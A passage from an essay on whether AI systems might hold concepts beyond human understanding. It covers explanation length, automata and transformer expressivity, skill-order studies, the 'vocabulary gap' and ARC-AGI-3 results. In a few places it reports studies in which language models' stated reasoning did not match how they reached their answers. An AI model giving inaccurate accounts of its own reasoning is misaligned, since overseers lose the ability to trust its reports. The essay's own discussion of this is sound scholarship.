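The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is much less hopeful, and argues that for some decisions of a superintelligent system, no explanation will be both completely accurate and comprehensible to any human. A complete explanation may be as complicated as the system itself, and simplifying it enough for people to follow means leaving things out, so that it is no longer completely accurate.

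Ordinary AI systems can already make decisions whose complete explanations are too long for anyone to read. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan after weighing 300 facts about the applicant. The explanation "Your income is too low" is easy to understand but leaves out the other 299. A complete explanation does exist, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every step in a network's computation amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But if a decision takes a trillion steps, someone reading one step a second would need about 32,000 years to finish.

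Every step in that record is simple arithmetic, so in Hofweber's terms the explanation is beyond us only *de facto*. People also rarely want complete accuracy. A mechanic can explain why an engine stalled without tracking each molecule of petrol. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only ever interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". Yampolskiy's argument does have force where precision matters most. Someone who has to guarantee that a system will never do a certain thing needs an explanation that includes any circumstance in which it would.

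Yampolskiy compares the difference between human and superintelligent minds to the difference between classes of automata, which are idealised computing machines. Weaker automata cannot do some tasks that stronger ones can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with ten states has to decide whether the brackets in an expression match, as they do in (()) but not in ((). It could have read from 0 to 10 opening brackets, which is 11 possibilities, so at least two must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are four and nine. If four closing brackets follow, the brackets match in the first case but not in the second, yet the automaton must give the same answer for both. A machine that can add a counter to a pile for each opening bracket, and remove one for each closing bracket, never makes this mistake.

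Humans and AI systems seem to belong to the same class of automata, so the comparison doesn't seem to support Yampolskiy. Every physical computer has a finite memory, so even the largest AI system is strictly a finite automaton, and so presumably is a brain. If both can use as much extra storage as they need, both can do whatever a universal computer can. Either way, the difference between them is in size and speed. People may still be unable to understand everything an AI system can, but the theory of automata gives no reason to expect a difference in kind.

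An explanation can seem too long to understand because the reader lacks a concept. Suppose someone knows the whole numbers but has no idea of division or multiples, and a machine marks 7, 14, 21, 28 and so on. This person could describe the machine's behaviour only with an endless list, but someone with the missing concept could say that it marks multiples of seven. When an accurate explanation of an AI system's decision seems hopelessly long, the decision may depend on millions of unrelated details, or on something simple that we have no concept for. In the second case, interpretability researchers would have to find the short explanation and see whether anyone could learn it.

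Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a person who understands some data can usually state its pattern in less space than the data takes up. But a shorter version can be no easier to understand, as they note of compressed computer files. A network might likewise compress what it has learned in a way that suits only networks.

### Telling an alien concept from a poor teacher

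AlphaZero can't be the teacher in Hofweber's incommunicability test because it has no language. Language models are more promising, but Gemma's trouble with "like" shows how badly they may describe their own workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite several studies in which models' explanations of their reasoning didn't match how they had reached their answers. So if a model today failed to explain one of its concepts to us, the obvious reason would be that it teaches poorly.

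Researchers could still design an experiment in which that explanation became hard to believe. Suppose they find a pattern in some future system that meets Harding's criteria, so that it clearly stands for something and the system relies on it. They call it K. Several further results would together count as strong evidence that K is alien:

- The same teacher, with the same methods, succeeds in teaching people many other concepts that they lacked and the system had. This would show that the teacher is competent.
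- Other AI systems that lack K learn it from the same teacher, including systems built in quite different ways. This would show that K can be taught.
- Some of the systems that learn K have less working memory than a person with a notebook. This would make it unlikely that K is merely too big for people.
- People who have mastered everything that those systems needed to know first still fail to learn K after years of varied lessons. This would make it unlikely that they merely need more preparation.

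A defender of Explanatory Optimism could reply that the lessons suited networks better than people, and that a better course might yet be developed. This is always possible, and a single person who learned K would prove the defender right. But the reply would become less convincing each time a new method failed, particularly if the same methods kept working for other concepts.

The researchers would also have to decide what counts as learning K. With practice, people might get good at telling when K applies, as the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. If they could do nothing else with K, they would be applying it by rote. The researchers could test them better by asking them to combine K with concepts they already had, predict what the system would do in a new kind of case, and explain why K didn't apply to a case that almost fit. People who could do these things would understand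 K in the sense that they could reason with it, even if they found it unintuitive.

Nobody can state a truth that humans can't understand, so philosophers who wanted to discuss a concept beyond human reach have so far had to imagine an alien who has it. If an AI system held such a concept, researchers could locate it in the network, switch it off and measure the effect without understanding it.

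## Whether AI systems have such limits themselves

An AI system that has concepts humans can't grasp might still be unable to understand other truths, and some arguments about human limits apply to it with little change. Fodor's argument that any structured mind is bounded applies to neural networks as well as brains. It has the same weakness in both cases, because a restrictive structure need not put any truth out of reach.

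The argument from evolution doesn't apply directly to AI systems, because they didn't evolve to survive, but training may have a similar effect. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to succeed at tasks they can score, so training doesn't reward concepts that help with neither. But as in evolution, useful abilities have by-products. A model trained on existing mathematics can prove new results, as some of OpenAI's October manuscripts show.

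The analogy with less capable minds can also be made for each new AI system, with an older system in place of the child or the monkey. The conclusion again depends on why the older system failed. If the newer system has much the same design but more training, the two are more like one child at different ages than like a monkey and a human.

Researchers know the exact design of an AI system, which they don't know for brains, so they can prove theorems about what the design allows.

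### What a transformer can compute

Most leading language models are *transformers*, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. In one pass, the model takes in all the text so far and produces one token, a word or part of a word. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of processing for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems a transformer can solve in a single pass within a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if each component can check whether enough of its inputs are on.

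Tracking shuffled cups is probably outside TC⁰. If five cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first and second gives BACDE, then swapping the second and fifth gives BECDA, and then swapping the first and fifth gives AECDB. Anyone can follow a list of such swaps one at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that computer scientists widely conjecture, but haven't proved, that problems of this kind lie outside TC⁰. If the conjecture is right, no transformer can find the final order in a single pass for lists of every length.

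This limit applies only when lists can grow without bound. A network could combine each pair of neighbouring swaps, then each pair of results, and so on, so twenty rounds would cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, swaps. A model with enough layers could therefore handle any list it was likely to be given.

Many current systems also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. A model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, and since everything it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, each stage has only one more swap to deal with. How much this helps depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, many problems remain out of reach. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly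 the problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the length.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the known bounds on what a transformer can compute when it reads an input of length *n* and writes *r* steps. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the transformer can do anything a simple computer can do in *r* steps, and a simple computer needs at most *r*² + *n*² steps to reproduce anything the transformer does. For 100 symbols of input and 1,000 written steps, the transformer's work is equivalent to between 1,000 and 1,010,000 steps on a simple computer.

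A transformer can simulate any computer if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write. The steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes transformers that gain extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly.

A transformer with unlimited notes is therefore much like Deutsch's person with unlimited paper. For both, being able to run a program isn't the same as understanding what the program is about. The theorems also show only that suitable network settings exist, and training may never find them.

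There are problems that no computer can solve. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, someone could write a second program that uses H to check whether the second program will stop, and then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. This limit applies to every AI system that runs on a computer, and to people as well if thinking is a form of computation.

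But this is a limit on answering questions, not on understanding the answers. "This program never stops" is easy to understand, and people can often prove it of a particular program. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration proved that any Turing machine with five states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape either stops within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program stops, but it doesn't identify a truth that an AI system couldn't represent.

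### Whether networks need preparation

Neural networks may need to learn some skills before others, just as children need to know some whole numbers before they can learn about fractions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested copies of ten language models saved at different points in training. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks built from them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as having appeared once a model got at least a fixed proportion of answers right, usually 80 per cent.

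The skills appeared in a similar order in all ten models. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average over the 45 pairs was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained mostly on ordinary language and one trained with a focus on computer code.

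This consistency depends on the definition of "appeared". When Liu and colleagues instead measured when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach a large fraction of its best score without being good at the task.

The evidence that simple skills are prerequisites for composite ones is weaker. In 54 of the 76 cases the researchers counted, a composite skill appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. In Doignon and Falmagne's model of prerequisites, a student could never learn a composite skill before its parts. The 3 cases where the composite skill came before both parts all involved giving the first letter of a word, so perhaps the models could use this ability within a larger task before they could reliably show it alone. The models usually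 scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that involved spelling a word backwards. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so these results don't show what much larger ones can learn.

The order in which skills appear can't show that one depends on another, because a later skill may just be harder or rarer in the training text. To test for dependence, an experiment has to supply or withhold the earlier skill. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio did this in 2013 with pictures of three block shapes, which could be rotated or enlarged. A network had to decide whether all three shapes were the same. When trained only on the right answers, the networks and all the other learning methods they tried did no better than chance. They then trained the first part of a network to identify the shape at each location before training the rest on the final question. This network learned the task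 perfectly from a few tens of thousands of examples.

The networks needed an intermediate concept to learn the task and, with the methods of the time, didn't find it by themselves. This resembles developmental preparation in children. If the researchers had stopped after the first result, it might have seemed that networks of this kind couldn't learn the task. This suggests caution about any claim that an AI system can't learn something, since a different course of training may be enough.

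*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares a language model trained in the usual way with three that first learned from formal material, and tracks how soon each acquires skills such as copying, changing word forms and reading comprehension. It concludes that early training on formal derivations helps models acquire skills. Mayee Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that one skill counts as a prerequisite for another if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. By that definition, a model without the prerequisite may only learn the second skill more slowly, which would not be closure.

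### The vocabulary gap

In each of these experiments, people chose what the network would learn from. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current AI systems depend on people in a deeper way. The systems are very good at searching and at recombining concepts, but they inherit their concepts from training data and rarely decide for themselves when they need a new one. Cao and Yang call this the *vocabulary gap*.

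They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. First, it should save effort across a family of tasks. Suppose the shortest solution to each of ten tasks takes 40 symbols, and a new concept takes 50 symbols to define but shortens each solution to 12. The total, including the definition, falls from 400 symbols to 170. Second, the concept should make at least one task solvable that the system couldn't previously solve within its search budget.

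The two conditions don't fit together well as Cao and Yang write them, because they count an unsolved task as having a solution of infinite length. If any task was unsolved before, the old total length is infinite, and any concept that makes every task solvable passes the first condition, however long its definition. But a concept that leaves even one task unsolved makes the new total infinite too, so it fails that condition however useful it is. Adding up solution lengths only for tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

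A larger problem for the question of limits is that a mere abbreviation can meet the two conditions. Cao and Yang discuss DreamCoder, a system that solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into new functions, and uses those functions to solve harder tasks. They accept this as a bounded form of concept invention, since people supply the programming language, the tasks and the standard of success. But each new function only abbreviates code in the original language. It makes solutions easier to find but doesn't let the system express anything new, which is much what Fodor thought about all learning. A system that failed the two conditions might therefore lack only time to search, which Hofweber would count as a *de facto* limit.

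Cao and Yang's evidence for the gap is mostly a survey of existing systems. They place them on a ladder with four levels:

- **L0:** The system answers within concepts that people supply, as a standard chatbot does.
- **L1:** It also improves its answers by repeatedly checking them against a fixed test.
- **L2:** It adds some abstractions of its own, but people still supply the tasks and the standard of success. DreamCoder is at this level.
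- **L3:** It invents concepts, keeps them, reuses them in other subjects and revises its own standards.

They find no system that clearly reaches L3. They also cite studies in which research ideas from language models were narrow and mostly combined existing ones. They report no experiment of their own and describe their framework as "primarily diagnostic and conceptual".

Cao and Yang suggest testing a model that has never encountered mathematics and has no concept of number. Researchers would show it five apples, seven chairs and three people, and see whether it forms the concept and keeps it for later use. Cao and Yang say that no current system does this, though it would be hard to check because ordinary text is full of numbers. In related work on vision, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found in 2019 that a network trained only to recognise objects had developed units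 that responded most strongly to particular quantities of dots. These units resemble infants' approximate sense of quantity more than a concept of exactly seven, and the network didn't use them for arithmetic.

The test may also be too demanding, since on Carey's account children don't invent exact numbers by themselves but start from a list of words that adults teach them. Failing it wouldn't distinguish an AI system from most people who have ever lived. It would be fairer to compare the system with a whole community that has had centuries to invent a counting system.

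A positive result would refute the claim about current systems if the system introduced a concept that its training hadn't supplied, without being prompted to, and kept it after the original task was over. The concept would also have to help with new kinds of task, such as working out whether there are enough chairs for the people, and performance on those tasks should fall when researchers delete the concept.

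The last condition matters because observers are easily impressed. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to discover many mathematical concepts by making small changes to short programs. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which small changes often happened to produce something mathematically meaningful.

Cao and Yang think that even a system that could invent concepts would face a second problem, the *verifier gap*. It would have to decide which concepts to keep before anyone knew what they were good for. People learned the value of entropy, for example, only by using it to develop theories and machines. But people face this difficulty too, and they have mostly dealt with it by letting many researchers pursue different ideas for a long time.

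### Unfamiliar games

The best-known test of whether AI systems can cope with something new is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize foundation released the test in March (ARC Prize, 2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, says the games were meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

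When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize took the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time human players needed on a level, divided it by the number the AI system used, and squared the result. A system that took 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scored 1 per cent on that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system with a low score may thus have had some success. The current version of the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes an easier human standard based on the upper median. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent at the launch and 0.50 per cent in the paper's April revision.

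| System | When reported in 2026 | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, revised in April | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own, with earlier reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Official | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | With features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

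The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same model under different settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI kept it and summarized older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these two settings. It would therefore have been a mistake to infer from the official score that the model couldn't understand the game, because the test had deprived it of memory of its earlier reasoning.

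ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's features, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The people were members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles.

Such scores may partly reflect practice with similar games, since developers of models released after March knew the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it had encountered similar puzzles. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on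 that type of game, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. This evidence concerns Opus 5, and Astra may depend less on familiar mechanics.

### Whether new rules require new concepts

People may be able to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 without forming new concepts, just as someone can learn the many rules of a new card game using only the concepts of suit, rank and turn. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately relied only on very basic knowledge that people already share. In ARC Prize's sessions, people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, whereas children take months to get from understanding "two" to understanding "three". The players probably weren't building concepts of that kind in ten minutes per game, so an AI system probably doesn't need to build them either. A perfect score therefore wouldn't rule out Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap.

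The games are still evidence against the view that AI systems can only apply rules from their training. Astra also made up its own notation as it played. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. The notation is compact, but length, colour and order are all familiar concepts.

In a separate test, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for patrolling guards. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks more like DreamCoder's growing library, in a setting less restricted than a programming exercise. Researchers could test whether any of these tools counts as a new concept by Cao and Yang's standard by checking what Astra can no longer do without it, and whether Astra uses it in quite different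 games.

Some evidence suggests that one system's discoveries can help another. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42, slightly above a human baseline of 95.4, after learning from manuals written by an agent based on GPT-5.6. This is a software company's own result on games that anyone can inspect, and a manual for a particular game may give the solution without teaching any new concept.

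ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

### Deutsch on present AI systems

Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers and existing AI systems are not. In his 2019 essay, he treats a program that pursues a fixed goal, such as a chess engine, as almost the opposite of a mind that creates explanations. He thinks such a mind must be able to criticise and change its own goals, and that nobody can specify its best ideas in advance. Cao and Yang make a similar complaint, that AI systems get their standards of success from people.

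Recent results make part of Deutsch's view harder to defend. In the maze game, Astra proposed a model of how the game worked, checked it against what happened and extended it when new features appeared. This is, on a small scale, the guessing and criticising that he considers essential to explanation. He could reply that Astra didn't choose to play the game, just as OpenAI's mathematical model didn't choose the problems in its manuscripts. But a student who solves a problem set by a teacher can understand the solution, so understanding doesn't require choosing the problem.

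Deutsch's guess that people became universal explainers in a single jump also makes it awkward for him to say that Astra can explain a little and no more. He must say either that it created no explanation of the maze, not even a simple one, or that it may already be able to explain everything, given enough time and memory. The uneven results on Witness fit more naturally with abilities that develop gradually. Deutsch could attribute the failures to missing knowledge, since people also fail at things they haven't learned, but then the failures wouldn't show that AI systems aren't universal explainers.

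In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman imagined a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had considered and why it chose them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The story matters because, without it, a correct theory might just be the result of a very long search through combinations of existing ideas. The story would be hard to assess, however, because language models' accounts of their own reasoning don't always match how they reached their answers. Researchers would have to compare it with records of the model's work and with the model's internal computations.
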